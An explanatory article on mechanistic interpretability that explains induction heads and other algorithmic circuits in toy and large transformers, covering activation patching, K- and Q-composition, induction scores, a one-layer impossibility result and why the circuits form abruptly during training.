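# Induction heads and other algorithmic circuits shared by toy models and large language models

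## What is an algorithmic circuit in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol. The model generates text by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data, but the procedure it uses to make predictions comes from training, which adjusts the network's parameters, billions of them in a large model, to improve its predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that procedure after training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working assumption that the parameters implement "neural algorithms", which are series of steps that turn an input into an output, with different parts of the network responsible for different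 steps.

Some of the steps that researchers have recovered from language models can be stated in one line, such as the induction head's rule, "find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it". The rule doesn't depend on particular words, and it applies to a string of random tokens as readily as to English. Other steps, such as the one that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", depend on facts about the world. It is natural to call the first kind "algorithmic", but defining the boundary between the two precisely requires care and some knowledge of how the model works.

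### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a tiny hypothetical circuit that is useful for seeing how circuits work. The prompt is "Nobel Peace", the correct continuation is "Prize", and each word is one token. The token to follow is "Peace".

The model first looks "Peace" up in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector, with some information about position mixed in, is the starting content of the residual stream at that position. The stream may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer of the network then reads from the stream and adds something to it, first through its attention heads and then through a block called an MLP (multi-layer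 perceptron):

$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\mathrm{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

Each part of a transformer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of all earlier parts' outputs. Researchers can therefore study what each part contributed, which is much of the reason this kind of analysis is possible in transformers.

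At the start, the vector for "Peace" holds nothing about "Nobel". Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. For the current position *i* and each position *j* up to and including it, a head computes a weight, and then it writes a weighted sum:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

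The matrix W_Q turns the current position's vector into a shorter "query" vector, and W_K turns each candidate position's vector into a "key" of the same length, *d*. The dot product of a query and a key is large when they match. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the second formula, W_V determines what information is taken from each position, and W_O writes it into the stream at the current position.

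The head's four matrices work as two pairs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study from Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, which determines where the head attends, and that W_O and W_V matter only through theirs, which determines what the head writes. They named the pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The split is reasonable because, if you record all the attention weights in a model that has only attention layers and run it again with those weights frozen, the logits (the model's final scores) are a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinearity comes from the QK circuits, which set the attention weights.

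In the invented example, one head in the first layer has a QK circuit that makes it attend mostly to the previous position and an OV circuit that copies the token from that position. After this head runs, the residual stream at "Peace" also contains the information that the previous token was "Nobel".

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. Each number in the middle is an MLP neuron. With suitable weights and a suitable threshold, a neuron can become active only when the stream holds both "this token is Peace" and "the previous token was Nobel", and its output can then push towards "Prize". At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the last position's stream into one logit for each token in the vocabulary,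 and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the stream at each layer. Recent ones use altered versions of both attention and the MLP, of which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give several examples. The reading and adding stay the same.)

### What a circuit is, and how to test one

The previous-token head and the neuron together form a circuit. More formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model's computational graph, made up of parts and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts may be whole heads and MLP blocks, single neurons, or features, which are directions in the model's activations that researchers treat as units.

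Good performance on a task does not reveal which circuit produced it. A model that completes "Nobel Peace" correctly may have the two-part circuit above, or it may have learned only that "Prize" often follows "Peace". *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022) argues that a model's success at a task described by a rule does not show that the model has internalised the rule, unless we also know that the model would fail without it. Researchers therefore examine and alter the model's internals.

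The crudest change is ablation, which removes a part's contribution. This can be done by setting the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may rely on the output having its usual average size. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) instead replaced outputs with their mean over a reference set of prompts. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. If every reference prompt began with "Nobel", mean ablation of the previous-token head would leave "Nobel" in place, and the head would look useless even if the model relied on it.

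Activation patching is more selective. It takes two prompts and three runs. In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt ("Nobel Peace") and saves its activations, runs it on a corrupted prompt ("Copper Lantern", say), and then repeats the corrupted run with one part's activation replaced by the saved clean one. The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), meaning the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

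$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\mathrm{patched}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{LD_{\mathrm{clean}} - LD_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 5 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the effect is 0.75.

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the part is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as the Nobel circuit shows. Corrupting the head's output, the neuron's output or either word's embedding removes the "Prize" prediction, so noising identifies all of them. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output puts "Nobel" back into the stream, but the current token is still "Lantern", and the neuron activates only when both words are present. A patching result always depends on how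 the two prompts differ. If the corrupted prompt had been "Copper Peace", restoring the head's output would have been enough.

Redundancy reverses the result. If a second neuron did the same job as the first, noising either one alone would change little, because the other would still make "Prize" more likely. Denoising, however, would identify both neurons.

These experiments test parts of a proposed circuit. To test the whole circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when it runs alone. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and compared its average logit difference over many prompts with the full model's. The gap is zero for the Nobel circuit because it is an invented example in which nothing else in the model matters. Real circuits are less faithful, though sometimes only slightly. In *Many Circuits,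 One Mechanism* (2026), circuits for making verbs agree with their subjects kept on average between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model. Barez and colleagues give a more cautious rule of thumb, that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. These methods are not yet settled. Zhang and Nanda found that the heads identified depend on how the prompt is corrupted, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports many cases in which a circuit found on one variant of a task failed on another.

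### Which circuits count as algorithmic

Calling a circuit "algorithmic" is a judgement about how people describe what it does once it has passed its tests. As a working definition, a circuit is algorithmic if a person can state its rule in terms of position, identity, order and number alone. Identity here means sameness, so the rule can depend on whether two tokens are the same but not on which tokens they are. A circuit is concept-dependent if nobody can state its rule without saying what tokens mean to people, for example that the Colosseum is in Rome, that two words rhyme, or that an aunt is a parent's sister.

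The renaming test is a simple check for copying rules. It replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, consistently and without merging any two, so that "cat" always becomes "seven", for example. A rule passes if it still holds after the swap. "Predict whatever followed the earlier occurrence of this token" passes because both occurrences change in the same way. "After 'The Colosseum is in', predict 'Rome'" fails because it depends on specific tokens.

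Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, formalize a related idea by defining tasks with templates that contain placeholders. In the simplest task, the template "αα" has the label +1 and "αβ" has −1, so AA and CC count as "same" and AB as "different" whatever A, B and C are. The corresponding notion in logic and programming is alpha-equivalence, under which renaming variables doesn't change a formula's meaning. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer with this invariance built in, because ordinary transformers tend to overfit to the symbols they were trained on. The renaming test checks whether a rule is general, but a network may apply a general rule only to tokens it saw in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that transformers with large embeddings fail to copy a symbol that never appeared in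 training.

The Nobel circuit fails the test, even though its rule can be written in token numbers without mentioning meaning ("if token 4,113 comes before token 907, predict token 22,860"). That rule is one entry in a lookup table, and the entry exists only because a certain prize exists. Elhage and colleagues found real entries of this sort, such as one that makes "nes" more likely after "K" when "Israel" appears earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Such entries seem to belong with the concept-dependent circuits, though bare lookups arguably deserve a class of their own.

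One part of an attention head can also pass the renaming test while another part fails it. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, most heads were largely copying heads, 10 of 12 in one model by their measure. The OV circuit of such a head passes because it raises the probability of whatever token the head attends to. The QK circuit fails because it attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next, which depends on learned facts about which words go together. The researchers also had trouble defining "copying". In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that carry over some mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which is a kind of copying whose rule can't be stated without grammar.

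Arithmetic fails the renaming test as it stands, because swapping numerals at random can make "2 + 3 = 5" false. It still fits the definition, which includes "number". An adding circuit depends on which token stands for which quantity, so someone describing it has to know this too, but nothing more about people, places or language. That is much less than knowledge of human life, so it seems fair to treat the two kinds of knowledge separately.

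Researchers have no standard definition to compare with this one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* labels one of its tasks "non-semantic copying", which is a similar idea. *AlgoTrace* (2025) uses "algorithmic primitives" much more broadly, for reasoning steps such as picking the nearest neighbour when planning a route. The older word "symbolic" has the same problem. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues examined seven properties associated with it, from human readability to generalisation beyond the training data, and judged most of them neither necessary nor sufficient. They kept two notions, one of which is close to the renaming test. It treats a rule as abstract if the rule does not refer to specific inputs, so "map any input to itself" is abstract but "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" is not.

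### Why researchers study toy models

Much of our knowledge of algorithmic circuits comes from toy models, small networks trained on a narrow or simplified task so that researchers can study them completely. Some learn an artificial task, such as adding two numbers on a clock face. Others learn to predict text but lack most of the usual components. The toy models that Elhage and colleagues studied had at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, had 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP.

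In a one-layer model, researchers can read the mechanism directly from the weights. Multiplying a head's QK and OV circuits through to the embedding and unembedding matrices turns each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding such a model to understanding a large database, in that no algorithmic mystery remains but nobody can hold all the contents in mind.

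Researchers studying toy models hoped to find simple patterns that would carry over to larger models, and they had some reason to. An attention head in a large model reads from and adds to a residual stream exactly as one in a toy model does, and some circuits in full-size models run mainly through attention. Toy models can also reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term universality for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models. Without universality, researchers would have to investigate each model separately instead of applying what they learn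 from toy models to models that no one has yet examined.

Elhage and colleagues thought their methods would apply to only a small portion of a large model, because their toy models had no MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. But they had already seen one mechanism, the induction head, in both toy and large models. Large models form many induction heads, and the basic building block is the same as in the two-layer toy model: a later head whose keys depend on the output of a previous-token head.

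## How does an induction head work?

Suppose a model reads four invented tokens, "K7 Q2 M5 K7", and has to predict the fifth. No statistics from its training data connect these tokens, but K7 appeared earlier in the text, followed by Q2. An induction head uses this to make the model more likely to predict Q2.

To do this, the head has to attend from the last K7 to Q2. Q2 is the right target only because K7 comes just before it, but the residual stream at Q2's position initially holds no information about the token before it. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer attention-only models solve this problem with two heads. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. An induction head in the second layer attends to the position whose recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token there.

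### Recording the previous token

To attend one position back, a head needs information about position. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add a vector of sine and cosine waves to the stream just before W_Q and W_K read it. For a single wave of frequency ω, position *j* corresponds to the angle ω*j* on a circle. W_Q can learn to turn the query's angle back by one step, so that the dot product between the query from position *i* and the key from position *j* is

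$$\cos\big(\omega\,(i-1-j)\big)$$

This is largest when *j* = *i* − 1. A single wave repeats, so it would also peak at some positions further back, but waves of several frequencies can peak together at the previous position alone. The trained head was less exact, attending mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the one two places back.

The record of the previous token also has to stay separate from the current token's own identity, since "this token is K7" and "the token before this one is K7" require different predictions. The residual stream has enough dimensions to hold both. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research found that the previous-token head's OV circuit copies the previous token into a new subspace. The induction head's QK circuit then translates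 it back into the usual token embedding for comparison.

### Matching and copying

Write *t_j* for the token at position *j* (as a vector with a single 1 in it), W_E for the embedding matrix, W_QK for the product of W_Q and W_K, and W_OV for the product of W_O and W_V. If we ignore rescaling and the other heads, the stream after the previous-token head has run is

$$x_j = W_E\,t_j + W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\,W_E\,t_{j-1}$$

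The induction head scores position *j* from position *i* by comparing *x_i* with *x_j*. Each of these has two parts, so the score expands into four terms. The one that produces induction takes the current token itself from the query side and the record of the previous token from the key side:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top}\,W\,t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{\mathrm{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\,W_E$$

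Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because an earlier head's output helps form a later head's keys. They write the term as Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W. Id, the identity, leaves the query-side information where it is. A^prev, the previous-token head's attention pattern, moves the key-side information forward by one position, and W compares the two.

W has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In an ideal induction head it would be a large number on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so that a token scores highly only against itself. Let that number be 6, after the usual division by √*d*. The last K7 then gives these scores and weights:

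| Position | Token | Record of previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K7 | none | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | Q2 | K7 | 6 | 0.993 |
| 3 | M5 | Q2 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | K7 | M5 | 0 | 0.002 |

The weight on Q2 comes from the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+3e^{0}} \approx \frac{403.4}{406.4} \approx 0.993$$

The head now has to write something useful. Its contribution to the logits is

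$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,M\,t_j, \qquad M = W_U\,W_{OV}^{\mathrm{ind}}\,W_E$$

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. M is a copying matrix if each token mostly raises its own logit. If it raises that logit by 5 and leaves the others alone, Q2 gains about 4.96 in this example, K7 gains 0.02 and M5 gains 0.01.

The head matches using only the record of what came before Q2, and it uses Q2's identity only for copying. The same weights would therefore work for any other pair of tokens, so both the matching and the copying pass the renaming test.

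In a context of 2,048 tokens, the length these models used, a single match with a score of 6 would receive only about 16% of the attention. It would need a score of about 12 to receive 99%. If the current token has occurred twice before with different successors, the ideal head splits its attention evenly and promotes both successors. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task so that only the most recent occurrence counts, which would require the head to also prefer nearby positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes that the task has several variants with slightly different solutions. If there is no match, the trained heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and write almost nothing.

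No real head can have a perfectly diagonal W, because the rank of W is at most the width of the head. That width was 64 in most of these models, far less than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Some different tokens must therefore partly match each other. Training probably makes these the similar ones, which is one way fuzzy induction can arise.

### How well the account fits trained models

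Elhage and colleagues first noticed induction heads by measuring composition. For each pair of heads in different layers, they multiplied the matrix the earlier head writes with by the matrix the later head reads with, then compared the size of the product with the size expected from random matrices. In their two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, between one previous-token head and several heads in the second layer. Most heads did not compose with any others and behaved like the heads of a one-layer model.

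Induction heads were also tested on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next.

A further test used only the weights. A positive eigenvalue of W means that some combination of tokens matches itself, and a positive eigenvalue of M means that some combination promotes itself. The eigenvalues of a random matrix are about as often negative as positive. In every induction head, those of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had picked out these heads partly because their K-composition was large, so the test might look circular, but large composition does not have to be positive. (Nor do positive eigenvalues strictly prove copying. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of a few of the tokens it reads.)

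The researchers later found a bug in the code that measured composition. The corrected measurements showed that the link to the previous-token head was as strong as before, but that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-step circuit is the minimal version, and trained heads often add to it.

Scherlis replaced the attention patterns of the previous-token head and the induction head with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a rule that attends only to exact single-token matches, or to the first token if there are none, recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

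Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied it to another two-layer attention-only model. A hypothesis close to the simple two-step account accounted for 35% of the loss that the researchers set out to explain, and a slightly more general one accounted for 89%. The 65% and 35% figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. Both suggest that the basic mechanism is real but that the two-step description leaves out much of what trained heads do.

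### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head computes its score from the token it attends from, the token it attends to, and perhaps their positions. Olsson and colleagues point out that induction needs the score to depend on the token *before* the one attended to, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer to copy that information to the attended position.

Induction predicts Q2 after "K7 Q2 M5 K7" and M5 after "K7 M5 Q2 K7". A one-layer head that scores by token identity gives Q2 the same weight in both sequences. Adding a preference for the second position would give the right answer in both cases, but it would fail on "M5 K7 Q2 K7", where the answer is in the third position.

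One-layer models learn skip-trigrams instead. A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens, "A … B C", in which an earlier A changes the probability that C follows B. The Knesset example, "Israel … K nes", is one. A head could learn to promote Q2 after K7 whenever Q2 has appeared somewhere earlier, but only if training had shown that Q2 tends to follow K7. It would do so just as readily when the earlier K7 had led to M5. (The head's weights must add up to one, so the effect of any single skip-trigram also depends on which other tokens compete for attention.)

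Attention heads make characteristic mistakes because their QK and OV circuits are separate. Elhage and colleagues describe a head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its OV circuit links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". No part of the head represents all three tokens together, so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

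A skip-trigram can do much the same job as induction when a word is one token in one place and split in another. Tokenizers usually store a word together with the space before it, so " Ralph" may be one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the single token " Ralph" contains both the part to match and the part to predict, so no information has to pass between neighbouring positions.

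Sanford and colleagues proved a general limit. Let *h* be the number of heads, *m* the width of the vectors and *p* the number of bits of precision. A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task on every sequence of length *n* must satisfy

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

A one-layer transformer can do the task of an induction head only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, *n*. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log *n*.

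The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice holds a list of *k* bits, and Bob holds a number *i* and wants to learn the *i*-th bit. If only Alice may send a message, it has to contain at least *k* bits, because she doesn't know which one Bob needs. The proof then builds a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place, and Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so induction at that last token gives the bit Bob wants.

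In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last token is a weighted average over positions. Alice can add up the part that comes from her own bits without knowing Bob's tokens. For each head, she sends Bob that subtotal and its total weight, which takes about *mp* bits, and he adds his own part. If the transformer always gives the right answer, the full message of about *hmp* bits must be at least as long as Alice's list. The argument doesn't work for two layers, because by the second layer the vector at each of Alice's positions may include information about the token before it, which only Bob has.

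The theorem holds even if the model can do unlimited computation at each position after the attention layer, so adding an MLP would not avoid it. But it describes how model size must grow with context length, and it rules out very little at ordinary sizes. A one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision has a size of about 147,000 by the theorem's measure, far more than its 2,048 tokens of context. The finding that trained one-layer models lack induction heads comes from experiments rather than from the theorem. Sanford and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bietti and colleagues, who found one-layer transformers hard to train on the task but could train two-layer ones.

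### A variant that passes positions

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, can follow the rule by a mechanism other than K-composition. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so attention heads can copy positions as well as tokens.

In "K7 Q2 M5 K7", an earlier head attends from the last K7 to the first one, which needs only a comparison of the two tokens themselves. It copies the first K7's position, "1", into the stream at the last K7. The induction head's query then turns that position forward by one step, giving "2", and so attends to Q2. If *k* is the position of the earlier occurrence, the score for position *j* has the form

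$$\cos\big(\omega\,(k+1-j)\big)$$

for each wave, with its peak at *j* = *k* + 1. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output helps to form the later head's query. (The remaining kind, V-composition, changes what a head copies. It had little effect in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart.)

Q-composition of this kind requires position information in the residual stream. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied don't put any there, and neither does rotary encoding, a popular method that adds position information only when a head compares queries with keys.

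Both mechanisms make the head attend to Q2 and promote it, so two models can pass every behavioural test for induction heads and still compute the match differently. Activation patching could distinguish the mechanisms. Corrupting the record at Q2's position would disable the K-composition version but not the Q-composition version, which depends instead on the copied position at the last K7.

### The induction score

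Reading circuits from weights becomes much harder once a model has MLPs and many layers, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

The induction score, or prefix-matching score, measures the attention part. Let *R* be the set of positions whose token has occurred before, and let π(*i*) be the position of the earlier occurrence. Then

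$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} A_{i,\;\pi(i)+1}$$

In the worked example, only the last K7 repeats an earlier token, so the score is its attention weight on Q2, about 0.99. Olsson and colleagues used sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaged the score over ten of them. On these sequences, a head that spread its attention evenly would score a few hundredths.

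Details of the score vary between studies. Wang and colleagues count attention to the token after the first occurrence. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) adds up the attention on every position that the rule would select and normalises the total. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the score to a model that handles both text and speech, using random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens and a mix of the two.

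Random tokens matter here because ordinary text would also give high scores to heads that attend to any earlier word that fits. But the score measures only the QK circuit, so a head can score highly without copying anything. Olsson and colleagues measure copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, by how much of the head's total increase in the logits goes to the token it attends to. Heads fall along a continuum on both measures, so any cutoff is a matter of choice.

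The score doesn't directly measure mechanism either. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that it correlates well with the sum of W's eigenvalues for the K-composition term. This links the behaviour to the circuit, but for large models the link is an extrapolation. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer, then head, counting from zero) were among the five with the highest induction scores. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest scores for attending to the previous token. Both are in earlier layers than the two induction heads, as K-composition requires, but that alone doesn't show that the heads are connected.

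### Recovering the circuit from weights alone

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who already had the two-step circuit in mind when they examined particular heads. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used a method that does not start from heads and their attention patterns. They trained an attention-only model with two layers, one head per layer and a residual stream of 16 numbers. Each input was a sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special token, *s*, appeared once at a random place and again at the end, and the model had to predict *m*, the token that had followed the first *s*.

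Stochastic Parameter Decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A small auxiliary network rates how important each piece is at each position, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies every piece by a random number between its rating and 1, and requires the model's output to stay the same. A piece can therefore have a rating of 0 only if the output is the same with or without it. A penalty on the ratings pushes the decomposition to use as few pieces as possible.

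The method could use up to 100 pieces per matrix, but it used only one for five of the six query, key and value matrices. In the first layer, the query piece was active at *m*, and the key and value pieces were active mainly at the first *s*, so *m* attends to the first *s* and takes information from it. In the second layer, the query piece was active at the final *s* and the key piece at *m*, so the final *s* attends to *m*. The second layer's value matrix used 11 pieces, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith attribute this larger number to the need to carry *m*'s identity, since *m* could be any of 128 tokens.

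The decomposition also confirmed that the first head attends based on position. Removing the position information from *m*'s query reduced its attention to the first *s* from 1.0 to 0.09.

This is good independent evidence that information moves from *s* to *m* and then to the final *s*. It is weaker evidence for the matching step. The token to match was always *s*, so the model only had to detect one particular token, and a single query piece and a single key piece are enough for that. A general induction head has to test whether any two tokens are the same. One piece on each side can't do this, because it reduces each token to a single number and multiplies the two numbers, and that product can't be high for every matching pair and low for all the others.

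## How do induction heads form, and do they need human text?

Induction heads form during training, without anyone designing them. A transformer starts with random weights, and training repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed early and quickly in every model they examined that had at least two layers.

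### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training. The smallest were one-layer attention-only models, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In each snapshot, they scored the heads for prefix matching. They also measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict better without any change to its weights. They measured it as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th.

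In models with more than one layer, the gap between the loss early in the text and the loss late in the text was below 0.15 nats until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed during the same period. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The final gap was about the same in small and large models. In the one-layer model, induction heads never formed and the gap stayed small.

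The loss curve also has a bump in this window. A loss curve usually falls steeply at first and then flattens, but here it briefly steepens again, which happens nowhere else in training. Because the loss is an average over many predictions, a visible change in it must affect a lot of them. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change. In their large models, it came 1–2% of the way through training.

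They compared each model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The models became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce both changes.

The timing doesn't prove that induction heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings fell in the window, and some small models went through the same change on a different dataset. But the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the two events may not coincide as closely as they seem. They also suggest a common cause, that models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction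 heads possible along with other mechanisms.

They therefore changed the architecture. In the modified "smeared key" models, each head *h* can mix the previous position's key into the current one:

$$k_j^{h} \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^{h} + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^{h}$$

Here α^h is a number that the model learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A head that learns a low value can match on the previous token without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this modification, one-layer models also went through the phase change, and deeper models went through it earlier. This is better evidence than timing alone, because making induction heads easier to form also shifted the phase change. The evidence is strongest for small models, where the modification made the most difference, and it leaves open whether induction heads account for most in-context learning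 in large models.

### Why formation is abrupt

Training adjusts weights in small steps, so it is odd that a circuit should appear suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain this by the way the parts of the circuit depend on each other. Single numbers can stand in for the vectors in their toy model. Let the circuit's output be the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, one for each part, and let the correct output be 1:

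$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

The second expression gives how strongly training pushes *a* upwards. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push is about 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if *b* and *c* were already 1. Each part therefore learns very slowly while the others are undeveloped, and the loss stays on a plateau. As all three grow, each speeds up the others, and the loss drops quickly.

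Singh and colleagues tested whether real induction heads form in this way by training two-layer attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then repeated one of them, and the model had to give its label. The labels were random in every prompt, so memorising them did not help. The models first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

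The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed in their finished form from the start, a method they call clamping. This let them see how the remaining parts develop when the others are already in place.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
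| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

The plateau nearly disappeared only when the model had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the previous-token step, matching and copying are three separate subcircuits, and that their interaction causes the phase change. Most earlier work had treated copying as the easy part and focused on the other two.

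Their models also formed more induction heads than the task required. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, but removing it from the full model lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the others compensated. When the researchers trained models with only one working head in the second layer, each of the eight eventually learned the task, but more slowly. Extra heads seem to speed up learning even if the finished model doesn't need them.

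Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found a second cause of delay, which is that an easier strategy gets in the way. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Every sequence had its own random set of probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself. If the current symbol is *i*, the best estimate of the probability that *j* comes next is

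$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where *c_ij* is the number of times *j* has followed *i* so far, *N_i* is the number of times anything has followed *i*, and *k* is the number of symbols. Take the sequence A B B A B A B B B A. B has followed A all three times, so the formula gives B a probability of 4/5. Counting symbols without regard to order would give B only 6/10. A two-layer transformer can make the better estimate with a statistical version of an induction head, which attends to every symbol that has followed an earlier A and averages them.

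The models learned in stages. They first gave all symbols equal probability, then counted symbols, and after a long plateau switched quickly to using the statistics of pairs. One-layer models never made this last switch. When Edelman and colleagues instead trained models on chains for which counting symbols was no better than guessing, the models learned much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The simple strategy thus seems to have delayed the better one rather than led to it. When each symbol depended on the previous two, the models went through a further stage of the same kind.

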